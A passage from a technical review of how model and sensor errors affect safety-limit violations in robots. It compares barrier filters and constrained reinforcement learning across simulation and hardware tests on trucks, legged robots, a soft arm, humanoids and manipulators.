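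Errors in a robot's modelled mass matter more when the safety margin is small. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested a simulated pendulum with a margin of 1.9 degrees and a backup layer that overrides unsafe commands. When the pendulum was 30 per cent lighter than its model, it swung faster than predicted, and the backup layer intervened on 30 per cent of steps. When it was 30 per cent heavier, the layer intervened on 5 per cent. On a simulated quadrotor with a margin of 9 degrees, the layer intervened on at most 0.2 per cent of steps in either case. These figures count interventions, not safety violations, and the two machines differ in more than their margins.

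### Random and worst-case sensor error

Random noise is a mild test because its effects partly cancel from one step to the next. Liu and colleagues compared it with the most harmful errors they could find within the same size limit. Their six simulated tasks required a car, a drone or a four-legged "ant" either to move fast without exceeding a speed limit or to circle without leaving a permitted region. The maximum error in each observed quantity was 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the others, in the simulator's units. Each result in the table is an average over 250 episodes, and the cost budget was 5.

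| Task | Cost with no error | Cost with random error | Cost with worst-case error | Worst-case cost after robust training | Reward lost to robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Drone, run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant, run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 121 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car, circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89 | 2.2 | 39% |
| Drone, circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42 | 12.3 | 49% |
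| Ant, circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 81 | 5.7 | 34% |

All six policies met the budget without errors, but random error pushed four of them over it. Worst-case error of the same size pushed all six over, with costs 3 to 54 times as high as under random error. A policy's cost under random error was also a poor guide to its cost under worst-case error. The running ant had the lowest cost under random error but the second-highest under worst-case error.

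The running car had used almost none of its budget, although by Liu and colleagues' lemma an optimal policy uses all of it. A low cost therefore did not mean the car had much margin. Worst-case error also raised its reward, from 561 to 625, so an operator who monitored only task performance would have seen an improvement.

Robust training exposes the policy to harmful errors while it learns. The table shows the version that had the lower average cost in five of the six tasks. That version brought worst-case cost within the budget in three tasks and greatly reduced it in the others, but it also lowered reward without errors by 11 to 49 per cent. Training with random noise was less effective. It reduced the running car's cost under random error from 16.7 to 1.0, but the worst-case cost was still 184.

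Real sensor errors often persist from one step to the next, but they aren't chosen to do the most harm. Their effect on a real robot probably lies between the two columns, but these tests don't show where.

### Gradual or sudden?

*V-OCBF* (2025) tests a safety filter with a learned barrier function on a simulated vehicle that moves at constant speed and can avoid an obstacle only by steering. The filter uses either the exact equations of motion or one of three learned models of decreasing accuracy. The results are averages over 500 episodes.

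| Average model error | Unsafe episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 55.9 |
| 0.015 | 1.7% | 54.9 |
| 0.029 | 3.0% | 52.4 |
| 0.045 | 3.7% | 51.9 |

The relation is nearly linear. The paper calls the loss of safety modest because the share of safe episodes falls only from 99.5 to 96.3 per cent. But the share of unsafe episodes rises more than sevenfold, from 0.5 to 3.7 per cent, which matters more to people near the vehicle.

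The crossing rate can change gradually when measured over many runs, even though the wall robot either crosses the tape or doesn't on any single approach. Suppose it stops 2 cm short on average, with bell-shaped scatter. If the standard deviation is 0.5 cm, it crosses in about 0.003 per cent of approaches. With a standard deviation of 1 cm the rate is 2.3 per cent, about 700 times as high, and with 2 cm it is 16 per cent.

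A researcher who tested only errors of up to half a centimetre would probably see no violations in a thousand runs and might conclude that the error was harmless. GS and colleagues' flat results for mass and friction therefore apply only to the range they tested. With sensor noise, the first 5 per cent raised the rate of unsafe episodes by 8 percentage points and the next 5 per cent raised it by less than 3. A policy that started with little margin would produce this pattern, but three noise levels are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

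### Errors that nobody put in the simulator

A simulated violation rate depends on which errors the researcher chooses and how large they are. If GS and colleagues had varied only mass, friction and delay, their safest policy would have looked robust. Lunardi and colleagues varied the inertia of the simulated arm, but the main difficulty on the real arm was joint friction. They also picked their margins by hand to illustrate the trend, so 0.4 per cent and 1.5 mm are not recommendations for a real Z1.

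*MANIGUARD* (2026) compared three policies in simulation and on a physical Franka robot arm. It used four matched settings, with 30 runs of each combination in simulation and 30 on the arm. Simulated and physical rates of safe task completion had a correlation of 0.88, but the correlation for violation rates was only 0.09. Small samples may partly explain the low correlation, since a policy with a true violation rate of 10 per cent can easily show 3 or 17 per cent in 30 runs.

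The simulator reproduced some of the unsafe behaviour. One policy, a version of Nvidia's GR00T model, knocked over the object in front of a drawer before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the real arm.

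## Hardware tests of tracking error, delay, position error and contact

To study one source of error on a physical machine, experimenters can remove the others, for example by tracking the robot with fixed cameras, or make that one error much larger than the rest. Researchers have done this with a truck, several mobile robots, a walking robot and a soft arm. In most of these experiments, they also ran an ordinary barrier filter on the same machine for comparison.

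### A truck that brakes late

Alan and colleagues tested a barrier filter on a full-size International ProStar+ truck without a trailer. The truck followed a car at 16 m/s (58 km/h). The car then braked hard, and the truck had to stop without getting too close. A human driver steered while the controller handled acceleration and braking.

In this experiment, h is the actual gap minus a required gap, which depends on both vehicles' speeds. With the paper's values, the required gap is 21.5 m when both vehicles travel at 16 m/s and 2 m when both have stopped. A negative h means the truck is too close, though it may not have hit the car. At 16 m/s, the truck's cruise controller aimed for a gap of 25 m, so h was 3.5 m before the car braked.

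In the filter's model, the truck always accelerates or brakes exactly as commanded. In a simulation with this model, the cruise controller alone avoided a crash but broke the distance limit, and adding the filter prevented the violation. The real truck consistently broke the limit both with and without the filter.

The team compared commanded and measured acceleration and found that the truck responded late. The two differed by up to about 4 m/s². If a mismatch of that size lasts half a second, the truck ends up going 2 m/s faster than if it had followed the command, and it then closes an extra metre every half second until braking removes the excess speed. When the team fed the recorded mismatch into the simulation, the filtered truck broke the limit there too, which is strong evidence that the late braking caused the failure.

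To make the runs comparable, the team recorded a car's position, speed and acceleration during one hard stop and sent the same recording to the truck's controller in every run. A real car imitated the motion, but only for visualisation. The replay removed any variation in the car's braking and any error in the data about the car, which left the truck's own response as the main source of error. The trials cover only one stop, from one speed, on one truck.

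### How much extra distance the truck needed

The team then added the input-to-state safety term to the filter, with α = 0.1 per second and an assumed maximum mismatch of 4.5 m/s². They did three runs for each of nine combinations of ε₀, which sets how cautious the filter is, and k, which concentrates the caution near the limit. The term also increases the truck's following distance when both vehicles drive at a constant speed. The team measured this increase but did not set it directly.

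| ε₀ | k (per metre) | Distance added to the 25 m gap | Lowest h in the trials | Guaranteed floor for h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 m | −1.27 m | −3.8 m |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 2.2 m | −1.03 m | −5.6 m |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 3.1 m | −0.86 m | −7.6 m |
| 5 | 0 | 3.5 m | −0.45 m | −253 m |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4.3 m | 0.78 m | −7.0 m |
| 4 | 0 | 4.7 m | 1.02 m | −202.5 m |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.7 m | 0.35 m | −4.4 m |
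| 3 | 0 | 6.2 m | 2.99 m | −152 m |
| 0.8 | 0 | 25.4 m | 22.09 m | −40.5 m |

The truck broke the limit at the four settings that added 3.5 m or less and kept to it at the five that added 4.3 m or more. This truck therefore needed about 4 m extra for this stop, or 16 per cent of the normal gap. None of the violations in the table was a collision. The required gap is never less than 2 m at these speeds, so even with h at −1.27 m the truck was at least 0.7 m from the recorded car.

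The lowest h was 3.2 to 4.4 m less than the added distance in all nine settings. Each extra metre of following distance thus gave the truck about one more metre of margin, whichever combination of ε₀ and k produced it. The extra term may therefore have done little more than move the truck back. Alan and colleagues could have checked this by testing the plain filter with a longer following distance, but they did not.

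The guaranteed floor did not help in picking a setting. The setting with the strongest guarantee, −3.8 m, had the worst violation, while a setting with a floor of −202.5 m kept to the limit. Consistent with the theorem, h stayed above the floor in every run. But the floor is calculated for the largest mismatch lasting indefinitely. With α = 0.1 per second, h would take tens of seconds to fall close to it, whereas the truck stops from 16 m/s in four seconds even at a gentle 4 m/s².

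The paper recommends settings with k above zero because they give much stronger guarantees for a similar following distance. This advantage is only theoretical, since the settings with floors of −7.0 m and −202.5 m behaved almost identically on the road. Even the strongest guarantee does not rule out a collision, because a stopped truck with an h of −3.8 m would already have hit the car.

The team treated the late braking as an unknown disturbance, but a designer could also model the delay and predict its effect. Kiss, Daş and colleagues do this for an adaptive cruise control example in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026). They note that a delayed controller tends to respond too late and then overcorrect, possibly by more than the motors or brakes allow. Their method combines prediction with limits on the command and adds a robust term in case the delay is uncertain.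 The truck trials did not include prediction, so they don't show how much of the 4 m a better model would have saved.

### Robots that follow a safe velocity

The truck trials are informative partly because some settings failed. Molnar and colleagues tested how well a custom-built racing drone and a four-legged Unitree A1 robot follow a filter's safe velocity. Both robots had to travel to a goal past obstacles at known positions, and neither failed.

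A motion-capture system and an inertial sensor measured the drone's position, so position error was probably small and tracking error was the main concern. The A1 estimated its position from its leg movements, assuming that its feet did not slip. It completed the course once by side-stepping and once by turning and walking forwards. Both robots used α = 0.2 per second and reached the goal safely.

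At this α, a robot one metre from an obstacle can approach it at no more than 0.2 m/s and needs at least 11 seconds to get within ten centimetres, which is a mild test for a racing drone. The team chose the drone's α using a simulation of a robot that reaches any velocity instantly, and noted that a higher value might have worked. In their simulations of a robot with inertia, α = 0.5 led to violations. They did not look for the α at which violations begin on the hardware, so the trials show that a slow enough approach works on two very different machines but do not show how slow it has to be.

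Daş, Ames and Burdick (2024), in *Rollover Prevention for Mobile Robots with Control Barrier Functions*, varied the allowance for error on a real tracked robot, the GVR-Bot. They drove it on a slope of about 27 degrees, where its tracks could slip and it could roll over. They set a limit on the position of the *zero moment point*, the point on the ground about which gravity and the robot's own motion have no tipping effect. The robot is safe from tipping sideways while this point is less than half the robot's width from its centre line.

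When a robot stands side-on on a 27-degree slope, its zero moment point shifts downhill by about half the height of its centre of mass. Turning at the highest speed and turning rate the team allowed, 3 m/s and 2 radians per second, can shift the point further by about 0.7 times that height. A filter can therefore prevent a rollover by making the robot drive or turn more slowly.

The team compared three fixed allowances for the disturbance. With the smallest, the robot left the safe set because the real disturbance was larger than the allowance. The two larger ones kept the robot safe but made its path more cautious. An allowance that changed over time kept the robot safe and still let it reach its goal, but the team had designed it to stay close to the actual disturbance along the path, which is harder to do on an unfamiliar slope.

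Sensor noise also caused a violation in the experiment. The filter requires the rate at which the measured direction of gravity is changing. One version calculated this rate directly from the last three accelerometer readings, which amplified the noise, and the robot left the safe set. At 50 readings per second, random noise of 0.05 m/s² in each reading becomes an error of about 6 m/s² per second in the rate. The proposed filter used an observer to smooth the readings, and it kept the robot within the limit.

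### A Segway and a robot dog with wrong positions

Cosner and colleagues tested position error on a modified Segway that had to stay within 2 m of its starting point, short of a wall of boxes. The filter took the Segway's position from an onboard camera and allowed for up to 0.4 m of error.

The team first simulated a constant error of 0.4 m. With a filter that ignored the error, the simulated Segway crossed the limit after 3 seconds. The hardware test used the camera's own error instead of an artificial one, and the team drove the Segway forwards at its top speed of 1 m/s. It crossed the limit after 6.7 seconds with the ordinary filter but stayed within it with the robust filter.

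In the ordinary filter's run, the estimated position never crossed the limit, so an engineer who checked only the data the filter used would have recorded a safe run. The team noticed the violation because they also measured position independently. In the outdoor trials, this second measurement came from the Segway's wheel encoders, which had closely matched a motion-capture system over short distances. The Segway therefore carried a better position sensor than the one its filter used, which is unlikely on a robot that depends on its camera.

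The paper presents one hardware run with each filter, both with a 0.4 m allowance. A smaller allowance might have been enough, and a longer drive might have needed a larger one.

The most recent of these experiments, from August 2026, has more runs. Rober and colleagues had a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, walk past two obstacles to a goal. They ran ten trials with an ordinary barrier filter and ten with their learned filter, from starting points spread evenly along a line. A motion-capture system recorded the robot's true position, but the robot used only its own estimate during trials.

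This estimate had two errors. The team added a sideways error of 15 cm, which placed the robot to the right of its true position. The robot also naturally underestimated how far it had walked by up to 18 per cent. At that rate, the natural error exceeds the added one after less than a metre of walking.

| Filter | Collisions with first obstacle | Collisions with second obstacle | Trials without a collision |
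|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 1 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Learned robust filter | 0 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

A trial counted as a collision if the robot's centre entered a zone around the obstacle that the team had enlarged to allow for the robot's body.

In the outermost trials, the two errors caused different collisions. When the robot started on the left, the sideways error put its estimated position on the wrong side of the first obstacle, so the filter corrected its path too little. When it started on the right, the sideways error alone would have steered it clear of the second obstacle, but it hit the obstacle because it was further along its path than it had estimated. The same 15 cm sideways error was harmful at one obstacle and helpful at the other, so a designer can tell little about the risk from the size of a position error without also knowing its direction.

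The learned filter received an error bound that grew during each trial to cover both errors, so it let the robot's estimated position come closer to the first obstacle, where little drift had built up, than to the second. A fixed bound large enough for the end of the walk would have kept the robot unnecessarily far from obstacles at the start.

If the two filters were equally safe and collisions occurred at random, all three collisions would fall in the ordinary filter's trials about 11 per cent of the time. The count alone is therefore moderate evidence. The recorded paths strengthen it by linking collisions to the errors the team knew about.

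### A biped on stepping stones

For a walking robot, a violation can mean putting a foot in the wrong place. *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions* (Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner et al., 2021) tested this on AMBER-3M, a two-legged robot that is 137 cm tall and weighs 22 kg. Its feet are points, so it can't balance in place on a stepping stone while it corrects a mistake.

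The barrier functions limit the horizontal position of the swinging foot to an interval around the next stone. The interval is wide at the start of a step and narrows during the step until it matches the width of the stone, which the controller assumed was 8 cm.

With an ordinary barrier filter, the worst violation was 9.2 cm, more than the width of a stone. The paper attributes this to joint friction and imperfect measurements of the robot's mass and inertia. The experiment therefore tests how errors that come from the robot itself affect where it makes contact, but not the effect of uncertainty about the surface, such as its stiffness or grip.

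The team corrected the model with a small neural network instead of adding a larger margin. They ran the robot, recorded how quickly h changed, and trained the network to predict the difference between that rate and the model's. They then added this prediction to the barrier condition and repeated the process. After two rounds, or episodes, the worst violation was 1.9 cm.

The team also used stones that were 10 cm wide, 2 cm wider than the controller assumed, which provided a small back-off. If the stones were centred where the controller expected them, the extra width was only 1 cm on each side, too little to cover a violation of 1.9 cm at landing. The robot still crossed the stones, possibly because the worst violation occurred while the foot was in the air, when leaving the narrowing interval does not yet mean missing the stone.

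A simulation with 4 cm stones shows why the team preferred learning to a larger margin. They gave the simulated robot's limbs ten times the inertia that its controller assumed. With the ordinary filter, its foot landed up to 2.0 cm outside the limit, and it missed a stone and fell. Three learning episodes reduced the worst violation to 0.3 cm. A fixed worst-case allowance prevented all violations, but the robot walked with hard footfalls and its torso bent too far.

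Unlike the fixed allowance, learning from violations requires the robot to make mistakes before the network can correct them. The robot's first hardware episode included the 9.2 cm violation. Such mistakes are acceptable in a laboratory but not next to a person. The correction is also most reliable for movements similar to those in the training data. For future work, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues suggest changing the controller so that the robot stays close to movements it has already made.

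### A force limit on a soft arm

In *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions*, Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested a contact force limit of 0.22 newtons, roughly the weight of 23 grams. Their robot is a soft arm with two air-driven segments, each 12 cm long, that bends in a plane. It pressed against a flexible plastic sheet connected to a force gauge.

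The filter used the sheet's stiffness to convert the force limit into a limit on the position of the arm's tip, then kept the tip within that limit without measuring force. The stiffness reported in the paper, 11.16 newtons per metre, puts the limit 2 cm into the sheet, but the text gives the expected maximum as about 4.5 cm.

The team moved the arm back and forth with a fixed sequence of air pressures that would exceed the force limit without a filter. They compared three filter tunings in simulation and on the real arm. The table shows the highest force as a percentage of the limit.

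| Filter tuning | Highest force in simulation | Highest force on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200% | 121% |
| Least cautious | 95% | 91% |
| Medium | 58% | 83% |
| Most cautious | 0% | 0.4% |

All three filters kept the force below the limit, and the more cautious ones produced less force both in simulation and on the real arm. But the simulation predicted the size of the margin poorly. With medium tuning, the margin fell from 42 per cent of the limit in simulation to 17 per cent on the real arm. With the least cautious tuning, it rose from 5 to 9 per cent. If that tuning had also lost 25 percentage points, the arm would have exceeded the limit by 20 per cent.

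Dickson and colleagues list several possible causes of the differences, including slow air pressure, a slow camera, and a sheet that moved in three dimensions. Without a filter, the simulation overstated the force because it did not model the sheet pushing back on the arm. The real sheet blocked the arm, whereas a simulated arm would have pushed through it, so in this case the real machine was safer than the simulated one.

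The team also removed a position error that a working robot would face. Before the trials, they inflated the arm to the pressure at which the simulated arm first touched the sheet, then moved the real sheet until the gauge read almost zero. When a robot touches a patient or a workpiece, its operators usually can't move the surface to match the model.

The softness of the sheet matters even more. A position error of half a millimetre changes the force on it by about 0.006 newtons, or 2.5 per cent of the limit. On the stiff surface in the earlier example, the change was 50 newtons. The result therefore doesn't carry over to a rigid arm pressing on a hard surface.

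Even the soft arm could break its limit, in both simulation and hardware, with tunings much less cautious than those in the table. The team attributes this mainly to the arm moving too far between control updates. In some tests, the tip stayed within its limit while another part of the arm touched the sheet. The filter covered only the tip, so it did not limit that contact.

### What a few runs can establish

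These experiments are better evidence about causes than about violation rates. The truck team changed only the controller, replayed the same stop, and reproduced the failure in simulation by adding the measured mismatch. That makes a strong case even with few runs. A violation rate needs many more. If a machine completes n independent runs without a violation, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below

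1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If three runs produce no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Each truck setting had three runs. For ten runs, the number in the Go2 trials, the limit is 26 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a violation.

More runs of the same kind would not fully solve the problem, because every Go2 trial had the same sideways error and every truck trial had the same stop. The designers also knew roughly how large the errors would be before they set the bounds, except in the case of the tracked robot with the smallest allowance, which left the safe set.

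The truck team's method also limits the use of the 4 m figure. They measured the braking mismatch after the first filter had failed, then evaluated nine new settings on the same stop. The least restrictive setting that passed, which added 4.3 m of distance, therefore needs new trials. A loaded trailer, a wet road or worn brakes could each change the mismatch and therefore the distance the truck needs.

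Engineers chose how each of these machines approached its limit, driving the Segway straight at the boxes and moving the soft arm through a fixed sequence of pressures. The results may not carry over to an optimised policy that chooses its own approach.

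## Learned policies run in simulation and on the real robot

The most direct way to find out how model error affects an optimised policy is to run the policy in its simulator and on the robot, and count violations in both. Few teams have done this. The clearest results come from a race car, a pair of legged robots and a small wheeled robot.

### A race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. They compared ordinary domain randomisation with SPiDR, which adds a penalty wherever the randomised simulators disagree. For each method, they trained five policies from different random starting points and gave each policy five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

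The car had to reach a goal past three obstacles. Touching an obstacle incurred a penalty equal to the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so faster collisions incurred larger penalties. The car also incurred a penalty of one for each time step it spent outside the arena. A motion-capture system tracked the car's position with little error.

The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. Each step in which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range had a cost of one. This limit already includes a back-off, so a joint could violate it without hitting its stop. The team chose joint angles because the real robot measures them accurately.

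On both machines, policies trained with ordinary randomisation met the cost budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the robot. SPiDR's policies met the budget both in simulation and on the robot. As and colleagues plot the costs without stating the values, so it is easiest to compare the policies by whether they met the budget. They found the same pattern on the Go1 with a second learning algorithm.

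The ordinary policies probably ran close to their cost budget. Training raises the weight on cost while a policy is over budget and lowers it while the policy is under, so cost tends to settle near the budget when a policy can get more reward by incurring more cost.

SPiDR's more cautious policies lost little performance. On the Go1, reward fell by a similar amount for both methods between simulation and reality. On the car, SPiDR's policies did better at the task because they were slower and did not overshoot the goal, as the ordinary policies often did. A third method, RAMU, was much less successful. It uses pessimistic estimates of reward and cost but trains in a single simulator, without randomisation. Its policies followed the Go1's commands in only 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial.

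The team also ran six simulated tasks in which the test simulator differed from the training simulators in ways that training did not cover. For example, a four-legged robot trained with one torso density and one level of friction and was tested with others. A car trained on a model without tyre forces and was tested on one that included them. Ordinary randomisation exceeded the budget in all six tasks, while SPiDR stayed within it each time. Tangri and Calliess later tested SPiDR in simulation with cost limits they chose to be binding. SPiDR stayed within those limits but earned less reward than their own method.

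On the simulated car, the policies still exceeded the budget after the team widened the randomisation range of one throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. A likely reason is that no throttle setting reproduces the behaviour of a sliding tyre.

### Setting the amount of caution on the real machine

As and colleagues tune SPiDR's penalty weight using the real robot. They start with a weight that makes the penalty about as large as the cost, then lower it in steps until the measured cost is close to the budget. If the first weight is large enough, the first deployment is safe. For the car, they tried weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and the lowest, 45, met the budget while still performing well.

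This procedure sets the margin by measurement, so it covers errors that no simulator included. But it also deliberately moves the policy towards the limit, which leaves little margin for later changes such as worn tyres. The team would also need fresh trials to report the chosen policy's cost.

As and colleagues also tried a plain back-off on the real car, keeping ordinary randomisation but cutting the cost budget used in training to 7.5 and then to zero. The cost on the car fell, but not enough to meet the true budget. The zero setting is a poor test of back-offs because training never produced a policy that met it. The researchers argue that a lower budget also makes a policy cautious in the wrong places, since it applies equally where the simulator is accurate and where it is not.

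### A humanoid that exceeds its torque limits

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) counted violations on the Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 motorised joints, in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*. They had trained its walking policy to respect limits on joint position and torque and to keep its ankles from colliding. When the robot breaks a limit during training, their method randomly decides whether to end the episode, so violations tend to cut off future reward.

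The policy ran for about a minute in simulation and about a minute on the robot, first alone and then with two versions of a barrier filter. The table shows violations per second, summed over all joints.

| Limit | Policy alone, simulation | Policy alone, robot | Torque-matching filter, robot | Acceleration-matching filter, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint velocity | 0 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
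| Torque | 3.14 | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-collision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.14 | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

In simulation, both filters reduced every figure to zero.

Without the filter, the policy made about three times as many violations on the robot as in simulation. Most were torque violations, which it already made in simulation despite its training. The velocity violations appeared only on the robot. The team added velocity limits later, in the filter, so nothing in training discouraged the policy from exceeding them.

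The better filter cut the total by 92 per cent, but nearly all of that reduction was in torque. Torque is the easiest of these quantities to limit because the filter sets it directly, although the robot accepts only position targets, so the team converted each torque into the position target that would produce it. Limiting velocity is harder because the filter has to predict how a torque will change the robot's motion, and that prediction depends on the model.

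Over one minute, the torque-matching filter lowered the number of velocity violations by about a quarter, from roughly 63 to 48, and the acceleration-matching filter raised it by about a quarter, to roughly 79. Differences of that size could be due to chance, especially if violations come in bursts when a foot lands. The runs are good evidence that the filter prevents torque violations, but they don't establish that it reduces velocity violations.

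The torque-matching filter changes the policy's torques as little as possible. The acceleration-matching filter keeps the joints' accelerations close to those the policy would have caused, and it needs the robot's modelled inertia to calculate them. In simulation, its accelerations were 14 per cent closer to the policy's than the torque-matching filter's were. On the robot they were only 1 per cent closer, which Muraccioli and colleagues attribute to errors in the model.

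The manufacturer's model of the H1 had a mass error of more than 8 kg, over a tenth of the robot's weight. The team added known masses to the model and used the result for both training and filtering. The mass error during the trials was therefore probably much smaller than 8 kg, though the paper does not give its size. A disturbance observer estimated the remaining error, but its estimate lags when a foot hits the ground, and the team thinks this lag probably contributes to the velocity violations.

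They ran harder tests only in simulation because of the risk to the robot. When the robot was commanded to walk fast without a filter, 84 per cent of runs ended with a joint exceeding its limit and 16 per cent with the robot colliding with itself. With either filter, every run ended in a fall, and the median run lasted about 3 seconds, up from 2.6. The filters limit joint movement and collisions between body parts, but they don't cover balance. A falling humanoid may be more dangerous to someone standing nearby than a joint that turns too far.

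The same team tested a Kinova Gen3, a robot arm with seven joints, using a policy that other researchers had trained without any safety limits. The arm worked normally from its usual starting pose, and the filter made no measurable difference. From the manufacturer's default pose, which did not appear in the policy's training, the arm exceeded a joint limit and its safety system shut it down. With the filter, it stayed within the limit. The unfamiliar pose caused this failure, rather than a learned tendency to work near a limit.

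### A wheeled robot with more collisions than its safety rate suggests

A risk-averse policy was less safe on a physical Clearpath Jackal than in simulation, even though its "safety rate" stayed at about 99 per cent. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* reports that collisions rose from 1.7 per cent of runs in simulation to 8.0 per cent on the robot, or about 40 collisions in 500 trials. Task success fell by 8.3 percentage points, and the extra collisions account for about three quarters of that drop.

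The safety rate is the percentage of states, rather than runs, that counted as safe. For each state along a recorded path, the team calculated the range of speeds and turns the policy might command if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. They tested nine combinations from that range and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision before the next command. A robot spends most of a run well away from obstacles, so most states pass. Even in the real runs that ended in a collision, 91 per cent of states counted as safe.

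The size of the increase is uncertain because the collision rates had standard deviations of 4 to 5 percentage points. The gap between simulation and reality was also unusually wide because the simulated robot was a TurtleBot3, a different wheeled robot from the real one.

This policy was trained with a safety margin, incurring a cost whenever an obstacle was within 50 cm, while a collision counted from 40 cm. The team limited the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes to 10. The policy's average cost over all episodes in simulation was 1.5, so it probably stayed below the limit. It still collided more often on the real robot than in simulation. The paper has no hardware collision rate for a less cautious policy, so we can't tell from the trials whether risk-averse training reduced the increase.

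The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) argues that when researchers move a policy from simulator to robot, they should examine the evidence for its safety as well as its performance. A policy may still succeed at its task on the real robot when an assumption behind its safety no longer holds. The Jackal results suggest that a measure of safety can have the same problem.

### Tightening the limit before deployment

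Some teams expect the real robot to come closer to a limit than the simulated one, so they tighten the limit during training. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Neighbor Action Estimation*, the team tightened the 2 cm displacement limit for a two-armed lifting policy to allow for the missing gripper coupler. The retrained policies lifted the real component in about 24 seconds without squeezing or tearing it.

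This is weaker evidence for back-offs than it seems. The paper warns that the original policies "may still cause excessive squeezing", but it reports no hardware trial at the 2 cm limit and no force measured on the real component. The team also added other protections, any of which could have prevented damage. The simulated policy issued four commands per second and the real arms needed twenty, so the team filled in the intermediate commands smoothly and discarded any that changed too abruptly.

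It is also unclear whether the reward encouraged the policy to use the full 2 cm. The reward depended on the component's height and tilt, and neither obviously improves when the grippers squeeze.

*Into My Arms* (2026) describes policies trained for AIREC, a care robot, to move a mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair. To stop the robot touching the chair, the researchers enlarged the chair's collision shape in the simulator, and this back-off removed the contact in the real world. A policy trained this way can work right at the edge of the simulated chair and still clear the real one.

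The enlarged chair also had to compensate for an error the team could not model. The simulation computed joint torques with a simple textbook formula, but the team did not know the exact equation the real robot's controller used. The simulated and real torques differed substantially.

### A humanoid and a drone without violation counts

In November 2026, Mestres and colleagues deployed policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a palm-sized Crazyflie drone. The humanoid walked, squatted and crawled. While walking, it had to keep its base at least 67 cm above the ground, and while crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 20 cm. The drone had to stay at least 10 cm from the edge of the arena and from obstacles, some of which moved towards it.

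The cost function directly encourages the policy to keep its distance from the boundary. Each unsafe step adds about one to the total cost, while each safe step earns a small credit that is zero at the boundary and grows with distance from it. For the humanoid, the credits over a ten-second run add up to at most 0.1, and the average total cost has to be zero or less. A policy that stays at the boundary earns no credit, so any violation would push its average above zero. The drone's credit also depends on the clearance predicted for the next half second, so it starts to shrink before the drone gets close to an obstacle.

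In simulated training, this method produced far fewer violations than ordinary reinforcement learning and earned similar reward. Ordinary training with a safety penalty did about as well on the squatting task, but only with a suitable penalty weight, and the team found that weight hard to choose in advance.

On hardware, the drone avoided its obstacles and stayed inside the arena, and the humanoid's policies transferred without further training. The paper shows these runs in pictures and videos but gives violation rates only for simulation, so the runs show that the policies can work on real robots but not how often they break a limit there. Mestres and colleagues also acknowledge that their experiments did not meet some conditions of their safety theorem, including the required number of simulated runs per update.

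### Vision-language-action models

Violation counts from real robots also exist for vision-language-action models. In *MANIGUARD*'s matched trials on a Franka arm, the three policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on hardware in all four settings. Simulation was much less useful for violation rates. In six cases it showed a clear difference between two policies, but the order held on the real arm in only two. A team could therefore use the simulator to choose between policies and find out what kinds of accident to expect, but would have to measure the violation rate on the robot.

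*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) added a barrier filter to one such model, π0.5, covering the whole arm and any object it is holding. In a simulated benchmark, the filter raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1 to 91.2 per cent and also improved task success. The team also ran the filtered model on a real Franka FR3 among moving obstacles and people. This test shows that the filter is fast enough for a real arm, but not how much clearance it leaves.

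### Did working at the edge cause the violations?

Three of these studies measured violations or collisions for the same kind of policy in simulation and on a robot. They also describe the training in enough detail to judge how close the policy was to its limit.

| Study | Was the policy at its limit in simulation? | Likely main gap | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues, race car and Go1 | Probably close to the cost budget | Dynamics, such as tyre forces on the car | From within budget to far over it |
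| Muraccioli and colleagues, H1 | Over the torque limit, with no other violations | Dynamics and late disturbance estimates | About three times as many violations |
| *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jackal | Probably not at the cost budget | Sensor noise, actuation delay and a different robot | Nearly five times the collision rate |

None of these studies isolated boundary-hugging as the cause of the violations. Model error can produce violations even when a policy was far from any limit, as happened with the Kinova arm. The policies in *MANIGUARD* are also a poor test because they were trained by supervised fine-tuning, not by maximising a reward under a constraint, so they had no cost budget to use up.

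In the H1 results, torque was the only limit the policy already broke in simulation, and it accounts for 5.8 of the 6.9 extra violations per second on the robot. This hints that running close to a limit in simulation makes violations on the robot more likely. But torque and velocity respond differently to model error, and the absence of velocity violations in simulation doesn't show how close the joints came to the velocity limit.

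The race car experiment with reduced training budgets is the closest to a controlled test. The simulators, training method and car stayed the same, and the real cost fell when the policy had to stay further below the true budget in training. This supports the view that distance from the limit matters, and shows that the distance was too small for the error, at least for a policy trained with ordinary randomisation.

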